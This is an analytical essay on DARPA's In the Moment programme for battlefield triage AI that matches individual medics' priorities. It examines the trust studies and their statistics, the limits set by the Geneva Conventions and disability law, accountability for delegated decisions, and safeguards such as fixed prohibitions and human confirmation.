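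The team changed all these things at once, so nobody can say which helped. Showing the rejected options seems a good candidate, because a decision to treat one casualty reveals little about a medic's priorities unless the reader knows who else needed treatment.

The team then rescored the same data with the calibration method. On the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

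### Changing the measure after seeing the results

Cohn and colleagues looked for a better measure because quality of life had given a poor result. They would probably have kept the old scores if both attributes had given good results the first time. Retesting a hypothesis only when it fails makes it more likely to pass by chance.

The risk of a false positive grows with the number of scoring methods a team tries, so readers need to know how many it tried. If there is no real effect and a team tests five independent methods, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold is about 23%. Cohn and colleagues describe only one replacement, so this isn't an estimate of their error rate.

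The new scores can also be reasonably defended on grounds that don't depend on trust, because the calibration method replaces experts' guesses about what an answer reveals with evidence of how people answer. Poor measurement also tends to hide real relationships, so a better measure should make a real effect easier to see.

The finding for value of life is better supported because it appeared before the rescoring, although it followed a failed test with different materials. The finding for quality of life is a promising hypothesis. Testing it properly would require new participants and a scoring method chosen before the researchers see any trust ratings.

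### Larger studies

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested a simpler kind of agreement on 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made a triage choice, then saw a made-up decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. In one pair, for example, the first option in both scenarios was a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the injury and its cause differed.

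When the AI's choice matched the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlation between matching and trust was 0.22 among the 45 people recruited through Amazon's MTurk and 0.15 among the 218 from Reddit. The researchers wrote the AI's decisions themselves, so the study shows how people react to agreement but did not test whether an AI system can produce it.

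Some participants could also read explanations of the decisions. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the most effect when the decision-maker already agreed with the participant, but their regression gives weak evidence of the opposite. Showing an explanation raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.39 when the decision-maker's choice differed from the participant's and by 0.10 when it matched. None of the interactions they tested was statistically significant, so the study does not establish whether agreement changes the effect of explanations.

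*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (Summerville et al., 2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, reports two studies. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes. The second used more realistic medical material and added two types of decision algorithm. Alignment again predicted trust, as well as willingness to use the AI.

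The most detailed figures for military staff come from McVay and colleagues, who recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division and report results for 64. Their slides are undated, but the study probably dates from 2025 or later because the slides cover matching on several attributes at once, an aim of the programme's second phase.

The researchers measured each participant's attributes and picked the targets that fit that person best and worst. The participant then rated decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline with no target. The correlation between alignment and trust was statistically significant both for single attributes (0.22) and for several at once (0.23).

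A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If alignment and trust both followed bell curves, a system with above-average alignment would get an above-average trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The design may also have inflated the correlation, because choosing the best and worst targets for each person widens the range of alignment. Ordinary systems that differed less would probably show a weaker correlation.

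When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they preferred to delegate to the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.22 because the two are measured differently. Some people give higher ratings than others, which adds noise to the correlation. A direct choice removes much of that noise, and it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

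The figure matches the programme's goal for its second phase. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, that goal was to raise the preference for aligned systems over baselines from 60% to 85%. But the baseline is easy to beat because it has no information about the user. The result doesn't show that medics would choose the aligned system over a competent colleague, or over doing the triage themselves.

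### The UK trials

The British trials of October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton, followed a similar plan. Researchers from Dstl and DARPA measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI that was either aligned or misaligned with the participant acted as the lead medic. The participant reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to it.

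Dstl lists four factors: merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and quantity of life. Because quality of life is among them, the trials could provide the new test that the quality-of-life result needs. But Dstl's March 2026 account gives no findings, and none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

These trials and Cohn and colleagues' studies hid whether the decision-maker was an AI. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of alignment, but the studies can't show whether its benefit remains when people know that a machine is making decisions about a casualty, as anyone using such a system in the field would. Research on how people react to that knowledge is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

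### Which results tested case-based systems

Cohn and colleagues had two systems built for their experiments: a language model and a case-based program that followed Molineaux and colleagues' design. The Delegate uses the same method as the case-based program. But the reported results combine the two systems, so it's unclear whether the case-based program earned more or less trust than the language model, or any at all.

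The two types of algorithm in the October 2025 journal paper may be the same pair, since its lead author works in the same programme. In the 64-person study, however, McVay and colleagues, who include researchers from Kitware, describe aligned systems built on language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek, so its correlations and its 85% preference are evidence about language models. Smith and colleagues used no AI system to make the choices, and Dstl doesn't identify the type of AI in the British trials.

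Molineaux and colleagues tested a case-based system alone in their triage experiment, but they measured its agreement with a target rather than trust. No published study appears to report a separate trust result for a case-based system.

This gap may matter little unless users can see how the system reached its answer. If they see only the decisions, two systems that make identical choices should earn the same trust. The Delegate's designers chose cases partly because they expected people to be more willing to delegate when a decision was justified by earlier ones. Cohn and colleagues hid all explanations, so their experiments couldn't test that expectation. A direct test would show some participants a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with the stored cases behind it.

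### Asking for advice and handing over control

People may like a system's advice but not want it to act for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 people in the US and the UK, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation.

A questionnaire measured how much each participant valued things like caring for others and personal achievement. The researchers then built three AI advisers for each person. For someone who put caring first, they worked like this:

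- The fully matched adviser recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The adviser that matched only on the decision also recommended the party, but because it would be good for the participant's reputation.
- The adviser that matched only on reasons recommended staying home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself.

After reading the replies, participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that matched only on reasons 40% of the time, the fully matched one 31% and the one that matched only on the decision 29%. People may want advice that shows them an alternative in terms they accept. Or the questionnaire may have misclassified their decisions. For example, someone who values caring may still have planned to stay home, so the adviser recorded as disagreeing with them would have agreed.

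Participants then considered the same three advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering a hostile public comment. This time they could refuse all three. They did so 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf on the same tasks. They refused 27% of the time when the adviser would draft a message for them to check, but Park and colleagues tested that role with different tasks. The third of participants with the strongest values refused drafts 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest values.

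Among participants willing to let an adviser act, choices split almost evenly between the three advisers. Matching on both decisions and reasons gave no visible advantage in the role most important to In the Moment. This is weaker evidence against the programme's hypothesis than it looks, because every adviser matched the participant in some way. An adviser that matched on neither decisions nor reasons might have been chosen much less often. Participants also hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

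The refusals still make McVay and colleagues' 85% harder to interpret. Their participants had to choose between two systems, so a medic who would have rejected both counted as preferring one. A third option, "I would decide myself", would separate a preference between systems from willingness to delegate.

A final goal listed on the web page for DARPA's *In the Moment* programme is a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across fields. Park and colleagues' results suggest that such a theory would need to include how much control the person keeps, as well as how closely the system resembles them.

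### Trust and the quality of decisions

A system can match a person's priorities, win her trust and still make bad decisions. The evidence that systems can match priorities is fairly good. McVay and colleagues' aligned systems matched their targets better than the baseline did on all four attributes, and on combined targets taken from real participants. The evidence that matching earns trust is weaker. The first test failed, but later results have mostly supported the idea. There is almost no evidence on whether matching improves decisions, because these studies did not measure whether more casualties would have survived or recovered.

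The lack of an agreed right answer only partly excuses this, because a simulation can still record whether a casualty is bleeding internally and how likely he is to recover. A system could give quality of life exactly the weight a medic wants but still misjudge which casualty will walk again.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies on ordinary medical AI, found that clinicians who trusted AI were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, and that wrong recommendations substantially reduced their performance. The clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so greater trust would help or harm patients depending on whether the system is accurate.

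*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that agreement with their own clinical judgement was an important factor in clinicians' decisions to rely on the model. One participant saw no reason to distrust it because everything fitted their own judgement.

But advice is most useful when it corrects a mistake, and professionals can be slow to accept correction. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists in an experiment switched to the right answer only 10% of the time when their first judgement was wrong and the AI's was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time.

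A system that copies a medic's decisions may also copy her errors, such as a habit of underestimating internal bleeding. She would find its wrong choices sensible because she would make the same ones. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems can amplify individual biases, and think such systems should complement official standards without overriding them.

Researchers could test whether alignment makes people less careful by planting medical errors in the decisions of both aligned and misaligned systems. If participants delegate to an aligned system just as often when it makes obvious errors, alignment has had this effect. If they still notice the errors, a system can share their priorities without weakening their judgement.

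### Whether resemblance is a good reason to trust

The link between alignment and trust has at least two possible explanations. People may trust a system because it shares their values, or because they think it got the right answer. A medic who is sure that casualty A should be treated first will see a system that chooses A as competent, whatever priorities led to that choice.

That inference is often sensible. Suppose a medic is right about 80% of clear-cut medical questions with two possible answers. She meets a new colleague who, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time). If their errors are independent, a good colleague will agree with her 74% of the time and a poor one 50%. After six agreements in a row, she should be about 91% confident that the colleague is good.

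A program tuned to her own decisions doesn't make errors independently of hers. It would often agree with her whether its medical judgement was good or poor, so the same six agreements would be much weaker evidence of its competence. A habit that works well with colleagues could therefore mislead her about the program. She would need separate evidence, such as its record on cases with known outcomes.

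Matching priorities are a better reason to trust a system once its competence is no longer in doubt. If two systems predict survival equally well, the medic can reasonably prefer the one that shares her view of which outcomes matter. Shared priorities are especially valuable when nobody can watch each decision, as in DARPA's "human off the loop" plans. Park and colleagues cite a similar point from economics, that shared goals matter more when a person is less able to monitor someone acting for them.

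Usually, though, people have to trade one quality against the other. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs how far a system shares their values against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. People already do this when they use a financial adviser whose fees they dislike because they value the adviser's skill more.

Suppose one program shares a medic's priorities completely but judges casualties' prospects correctly only 70% of the time. Another follows her priorities in 85% of choices and judges prospects correctly 95% of the time. If a good decision by her standards requires both parts to be right, and the two kinds of error are independent, the first program makes a good decision 70% of the time and the second about 81%. She should delegate to the second, even though it follows her priorities less closely. The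 better choice can also depend on what actions each program can take. A program that can redirect a helicopter may save someone who would die under a perfectly aligned program that can't.

The same paper distinguishes between trusting a system with any problem and trusting it with a particular kind. Trusting it with any problem requires near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in the system's beliefs, which people rarely have good reason for. Six probes about two attributes fall far short of that standard. They could justify letting the system make a much narrower kind of choice, such as who gets the next seat on an evacuation flight, if researchers had also tested its medical accuracy on that kind of choice.

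## Whose priorities a system may copy

A medic might trust the Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate to fill an evacuation flight because it puts her own unit first, as she would. In that case, a close match with her priorities is the problem. The objection has three steps:

1. A trusted person's decisions show what that person prioritises.
2. What a person prioritises may be wrong or unlawful.
3. A system that faithfully copies those priorities may therefore act wrongly or unlawfully.

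The first step is only roughly true, because a choice can also reflect a bad prediction or a passing mood, and this makes matters worse. In Kitware's probe about a soldier and an enemy, a medic who chose the soldier because the soldier's injuries were more urgent acted lawfully but got the top score for ingroup bias. A program that matches this score may favour the medic's comrades even when an enemy's injuries are more urgent.

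DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a key attribute as something that shapes an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". A surgeon's skill is therefore little evidence that she is right to favour her comrades. This weakens a reply that a defender might make to the second step, that the programme copies only trusted experts.

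Copying a biased medic also increases the harm, because her bias would otherwise affect only the casualties she treats. One use imagined in DARPA's 2022 call for proposals would make a carefully chosen group of experts the standard for triage algorithms "across the entire force".

### Measuring a priority and acting on it

A natural defence of the programme is that measuring an attribute does not endorse it. Measurement can even be a safeguard, since a hospital could use affiliation scores to keep medics with a strong bias out of the case base. DARPA wanted attributes that people could understand, partly so that they could choose decision-makers who suited the situation.

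According to Langford, researchers in the British trials measured favouritism based on affiliation or role. The casualties were simulated, so no one lost treatment, which is a good defence of such research.

The defence fails once someone uses the score as a target for real casualties. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 on affiliation focus. One program copies her and averages 0.9, while another ignores affiliation and averages 0. If the alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the program's average and the medic's, the first program scores 1.0 and the second 0.1, although only the second treats people impartially.

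Choosing attributes because they predict trust creates a similar problem. Soldiers may well trust a medic who favours them, so affiliation could predict trust and still be a bad basis for treatment.

The prompts that Ravichandran and colleagues gave their language models show how easily a measure of someone's priorities can become an instruction to act on them. In military triage, the prompt for high moral desert allows the model to withhold resources from people hurt through wrongdoing or their own neglect. It also tells the model to stay within reliable medical guidance, but following both instructions may be impossible. The prompt for low moral desert suggests going by medical urgency instead. The software offers both as settings, although only the low one matches ordinary medical practice. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* warns that malevolent actors could use such methods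 for their own purposes, but a well-meaning user could also do harm by entering an honest profile of their priorities.

### Favouring one's own unit

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine priority in treatment. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinion and similar criteria. The Convention is still in force, and every member of the United Nations is a party to it.

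Article 12 mainly protects wounded and sick members of armed forces in wars between states. Article 10 of Additional Protocol I, from 1977, extends the principle to civilians and allows distinctions only on medical grounds. The United Kingdom has ratified that protocol, but the United States has not. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule as customary law that also applies in civil wars.

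A high score on affiliation focus is therefore hard to defend as a target. The rule also applies within one army. If a medic treats a soldier from her own platoon before a more urgent casualty from another platoon, her reason is still not a medical one.

A wounded prisoner depends entirely on the enemy's medics, and each army's wounded are safer if both sides follow the rule of treating by need. The ethicist Michael Gross has argued, however, that military medics have special obligations to their compatriots, much as people do to friends and family. Soldiers may also take risks because they expect their own side to look after them. Even someone persuaded by Gross would have to change the law openly, rather than let a program depart from it by matching a profile.

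The rule still leaves room for judgement. Prognosis is a medical reason, so triage systems that treat casualties last if they are beyond saving are widely accepted as lawful. Medics can also disagree about which of two injuries is more urgent. But if two casualties need treatment equally urgently, nothing in the wording of Article 12 permits medics to choose between them by unit. Drawing lots or treating whoever arrived first would be safer.

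### Favouring a better recovery

Quality of life is harder to judge than a patient's recovery, which is a medical matter. Health economists often account for it using *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. They multiply the years a person is expected to live by a weight for the quality of those years, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

Take two casualties who will both die without treatment and would each live another 40 years if they survived. A would recover fully. B has used a wheelchair since long before the explosion and would return to his earlier condition. Treatment would save A 70% of the time and B 90% of the time. With invented quality weights, the comparison looks like this:

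| Measure | A | B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with treatment | 70% | 90% | B |
| Expected years of life | 28 | 36 | B |
| Expected QALYs if the public rates B's condition at 0.7 | 28 | 25.2 | A |
| Expected QALYs if B rates his own condition at 0.9 | 28 | 32.4 | B |

With the public's weight, the calculation puts A first even though B is more likely to survive. The philosopher John Harris called this *double jeopardy* in the 1980s because B is already disabled, and the disability then counts against him when he needs help to stay alive.

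There is also a serious case for counting quality of life. Patients care about it, and a measure that counted only survival would give no credit for saving a leg or relieving severe pain. Peter Singer and colleagues argued in a 1995 reply to Harris that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the system that produced the most QALYs, because it would give them the best prospects overall. Their argument holds only if the weights are right and people would accept a small risk of being passed over in an emergency.

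The weights are a weak point because people often misjudge what a disability will be like. In a Harvard Gazette interview (2025), an expert on end-of-life decisions points out that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, even with quadriplegia. This is a good reason not to rely on a medic's quick impression of someone's future, though it doesn't mean that every patient adapts.

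Disability law in the United States reflects these concerns. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money or that federal agencies run. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under it that covers most hospitals. The rule bars them from denying treatment because they think a disabled person's life is worth less, and from limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The public's weight in the table applies such a discount to B.

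Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024, so a hospital should check the rule's current status before relying on it. Section 504 protects people "in the United States", so it is doubtful that the law applies to a field hospital abroad. The law would matter much more if a civilian hospital adopted the Delegate.

British law leaves more room to justify unfavourable treatment arising from a disability. Under the Equality Act 2010, a service provider can defend such treatment as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to decide which treatments the health service should fund. But in March 2020, after disability groups objected, it changed its guidance on critical care for COVID-19 so that doctors would not apply a frailty scale to people with stable long-term disabilities.

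A reasonable dividing line is between choosing a treatment for one patient and choosing between patients. A surgeon who picks the operation most likely to save a soldier's ability to walk is serving that soldier, but one who leaves a wheelchair user until last because he will never walk is judging the value of his life. The definition that Cohn and colleagues use for high quality-of-life priority refers to good function after treatment, without separating the effects of the new injury from those of a disability the patient already had. Unless designers record the two separately, the same score could cover both kinds of decision.

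### The medic, the commander, the patient and the public

The medic has the strongest practical claim because she can see the casualties and knows what she can do for them. But her role authorises her to make medical judgements, not to impose her views about whose life is worth more.

A commander has legitimate authority over the mission and over where medical teams and helicopters go. The programme's case for adjustable systems relies partly on this authority, since DARPA argued at the launch that a commander's intent changes between situations. Article 12 limits that argument. A commander can send the only ambulance to one village rather than another, but can't order medics to treat an intelligence officer whom the mission needs before a more urgent casualty.

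Patients have the best claim to say what their own recovery would be worth to them, but a much weaker claim to decide between themselves and a stranger, because they have an interest in the answer. A fair system could therefore use B's own weight of 0.9 for his condition but let someone else choose between A and B.

An unconscious casualty can't say how much weight a priority should get. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) considers one possible solution, an AI called Caredecider that patients would appoint to make their medical decisions. They would fill in a profile and sign a legal form, and the system might also learn from other patients' decisions. At best, it could represent someone's wishes more accurately than a relative or a written directive, but at worst it could make decisions that the patient had never considered. The armed forces could at least ask soldiers about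 their wishes before deployment, though a healthy 20-year-old may be wrong about how he would feel after losing his legs.

McVay and colleagues say In the Moment's methods could also support patient advocates by bringing a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. The objection that a system may copy bad priorities applies much less here, because the system follows the values of the patient who lives with the result, and nobody else loses treatment.

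The public has a claim because it pays for the care and lives under the rules. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from laypeople and professionals. It would record both what people actually choose (*descriptive* decisions) and what they think they should choose (*normative* decisions). Systems like the Delegate could use the difference. If medics often favour their own unit in exercises but say afterwards that they shouldn't, the system should not treat the favouritism as a value they want copied.

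Kohane plans to test language models in settings ranging from rural India to Chinese and American cities. Asked at a conference whether ethical codes would have to vary by postal code, he said that developers can and should adjust models to local differences, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). That seems right for questions such as how strongly to pursue treatment near the end of life. Local adjustment would be a mistake when deciding the order in which medics treat wounded prisoners, because protection that depended on local opinion would fail where prisoners most needed it.

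Public opinion can also be discriminatory. In 1992, the US government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its Medicaid programme, partly because the ranking relied on a public survey that rated life with a disability as worse than life without one. Better surveys wouldn't settle individual cases either. Kohane thinks choices between two patients are unlikely to consistently follow general preferences about age, sex or QALYs, because these factors interact with each patient's circumstances. At Mount Sinai, he proposed models that take account of patients, carers and doctors and flag any case that a general policy doesn't fit.

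In the Moment has its own ethics advisers. DARPA's podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) features Dave Cotting and Sarah Daly of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Lauren Diaz and Ellie Tyler of the University of Maryland laboratory, alongside the technical teams. Its questions include whether it matters that AI systems reflect the morals of trustworthy people, and which characteristics matter most.

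The call for proposals also required the policy team to advise the other teams on ethics and rules of engagement, and to draft a certification model for deciding when adopting a triage algorithm would be appropriate. DARPA asked the team to recommend changes to defence policy that would make the best use of the technology as well. These duties conflict, because a team looking for ways to use a system is badly placed to conclude that nobody should use it. A separate body would be a more credible certifier.

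DARPA also wanted the ethics process to extend the "virtuous intentions and actions" of the trusted experts, among others. This assumes that their intentions are virtuous, but the objection is that they may not be.

### Who answers for a delegated decision

Suppose a captain runs a casualty post with the Delegate set to a colonel's profile. The program treats casualty A, and casualty B dies, although the captain would have treated B. The colonel never saw either man. The programmers can reply that the system matched its target, and the people who measured the colonel's priorities can reply that they did not choose him as the model.

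Under international law, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, but B's family can't tell from that who made the decision. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death feels regret or did their best. The colonel might regret an answer he gave to a probe months earlier, but giving that answer was very different from deciding about B.

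Military decision systems in general have this problem. The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* finds that unclear boundaries between recommending an action and taking it create gaps in accountability, which current military doctrine and technical frameworks do not close.

DARPA's example of a hospital commander largely avoids the gap, because the system copies the person who is already in charge. The gap does appear in its other example, in which soldiers with little medical training use a model of distant experts. In its call for proposals, DARPA also compares the Delegate's kind of system with self-driving cars, where insurance can compensate for some of the harm when a car and its driver would have decided differently. DARPA acknowledges that difficult military decisions have no equivalent to this insurance.

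The clearest arrangement would make whoever sets the target answerable for the choices that follow from it, and the designers answerable if the program misses its target or misreads the injuries. This is fair only if the person setting the target has real control. Approving "0.8 on quality of life" would not be enough, because changing the similarity weights can reverse a choice while the target stays the same. The captain would need to see how the program handles a good range of hard cases, be free to reject the colonel's profile, and be able to stop the system when conditions change.

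Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter form of control in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*. Their British project, ATRACT, is developing a drone that finds wounded soldiers and monitors their vital signs. A medic uses the information but keeps authority over triage categories, treatment and evacuation. They call this *meaningful human control*. The drone had not reached the testing phase when they wrote. They expect later versions to be more autonomous, which would raise questions they leave open.

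For In the Moment, DARPA took the opposite position and excluded designs that needed a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions during use. Human control would therefore have to come earlier, as it does when a commander issues standing orders. Such control can be meaningful if the commander can foresee how the orders will apply, but it becomes much weaker when the system is used in a situation unlike any it was tested in.

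### Limits that designers can build in

Each of the main safeguards leaves a different gap.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | Treating a less urgent casualty first because of his unit | The program misjudges urgency |
| Restricted list of attributes | A user setting a high target for affiliation | Unit loyalty still influences the stored decisions |
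| Human confirmation | A choice that the reviewer recognises as wrong | The reviewer shares the bias or trusts the program too much |
| Published label of values | A hospital adopting a system without knowing its priorities | The hospital reads the label and uses the system anyway |

**Fixed prohibitions.** Lee and colleagues recommend combining learned behaviour with "ethical hard stops" that no instruction can override, including limits from the Geneva Conventions where designers can identify them. The Delegate could apply this by discarding any action that puts a less urgent casualty first, then using the profile to choose among the rest. The rule would also help against forged orders, a threat the ATRACT team takes seriously. An attacker who could change the Delegate's target might redirect care without altering any medical facts.

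A hard stop depends on how the program perceives the situation. Lee and colleagues cite warehouse robots that failed to detect workers in reflective vests because of gaps in their training data. They suggest that a fixed rule to slow down when unsure might have protected the workers. Similarly, the Delegate would need a cautious rule for cases where it can't tell whose injury is more urgent. A fixed rule can also block a defensible choice, such as treating a lightly wounded medic first so she can help save everyone else.

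**A restricted list of attributes.** Designers also need to decide which attributes the program can use, because a ban on putting less urgent casualties first doesn't determine what may break a tie. On a plain reading of Article 12, affiliation, merit and mission should not affect the order of treatment. The program can still try to save as many lives as possible, because that depends on prognosis. It can consider quality of life only if it separates new injuries from existing disabilities.

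Removing affiliation from the list does not remove it from the cases, and the program may have learned to use unit membership when it estimates something else. Designers could test for this by running each choice twice, swapping the casualties' units the second time. They would also have to swap uniforms, languages and other clues to unit membership, while keeping everything else the same. If the program then chooses a different injury to treat first, unit membership has influenced the result.

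The same test is harder to apply to disability, because an old spinal injury may affect a patient's chance of survival. The designers would first have to estimate survival with the disability included and hold that estimate fixed. If removing the disability from the case then changed the choice, the program would be giving the patient's life less weight because of the disability.

**Human confirmation.** A person who approves each decision can catch errors that no rule covers, but may defer to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes experiments in which participants identified targets in a simulated drone mission and then heard an AI's opinion. When the AI randomly disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell sharply. Triage is a different task, but it involves similar pressure and uncertainty.

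If the Delegate copies a medic's preference for her own unit, she is the reviewer least likely to object. Confirmation would work better if the reviewer had a different profile, or if the reviewer saw the casualties' injuries but not their units and made a choice before seeing the program's.

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal by Kohane, the legal scholar Susan Wolf and others to label clinical AI tools with their values, such as saving money, respecting patients' choices or treating aggressively. A label for the Delegate could name the attributes in use, the target, the source of the cases and the person who approved them. It wouldn't prevent a bad decision, but B's family and any later investigator would know whom to ask first.
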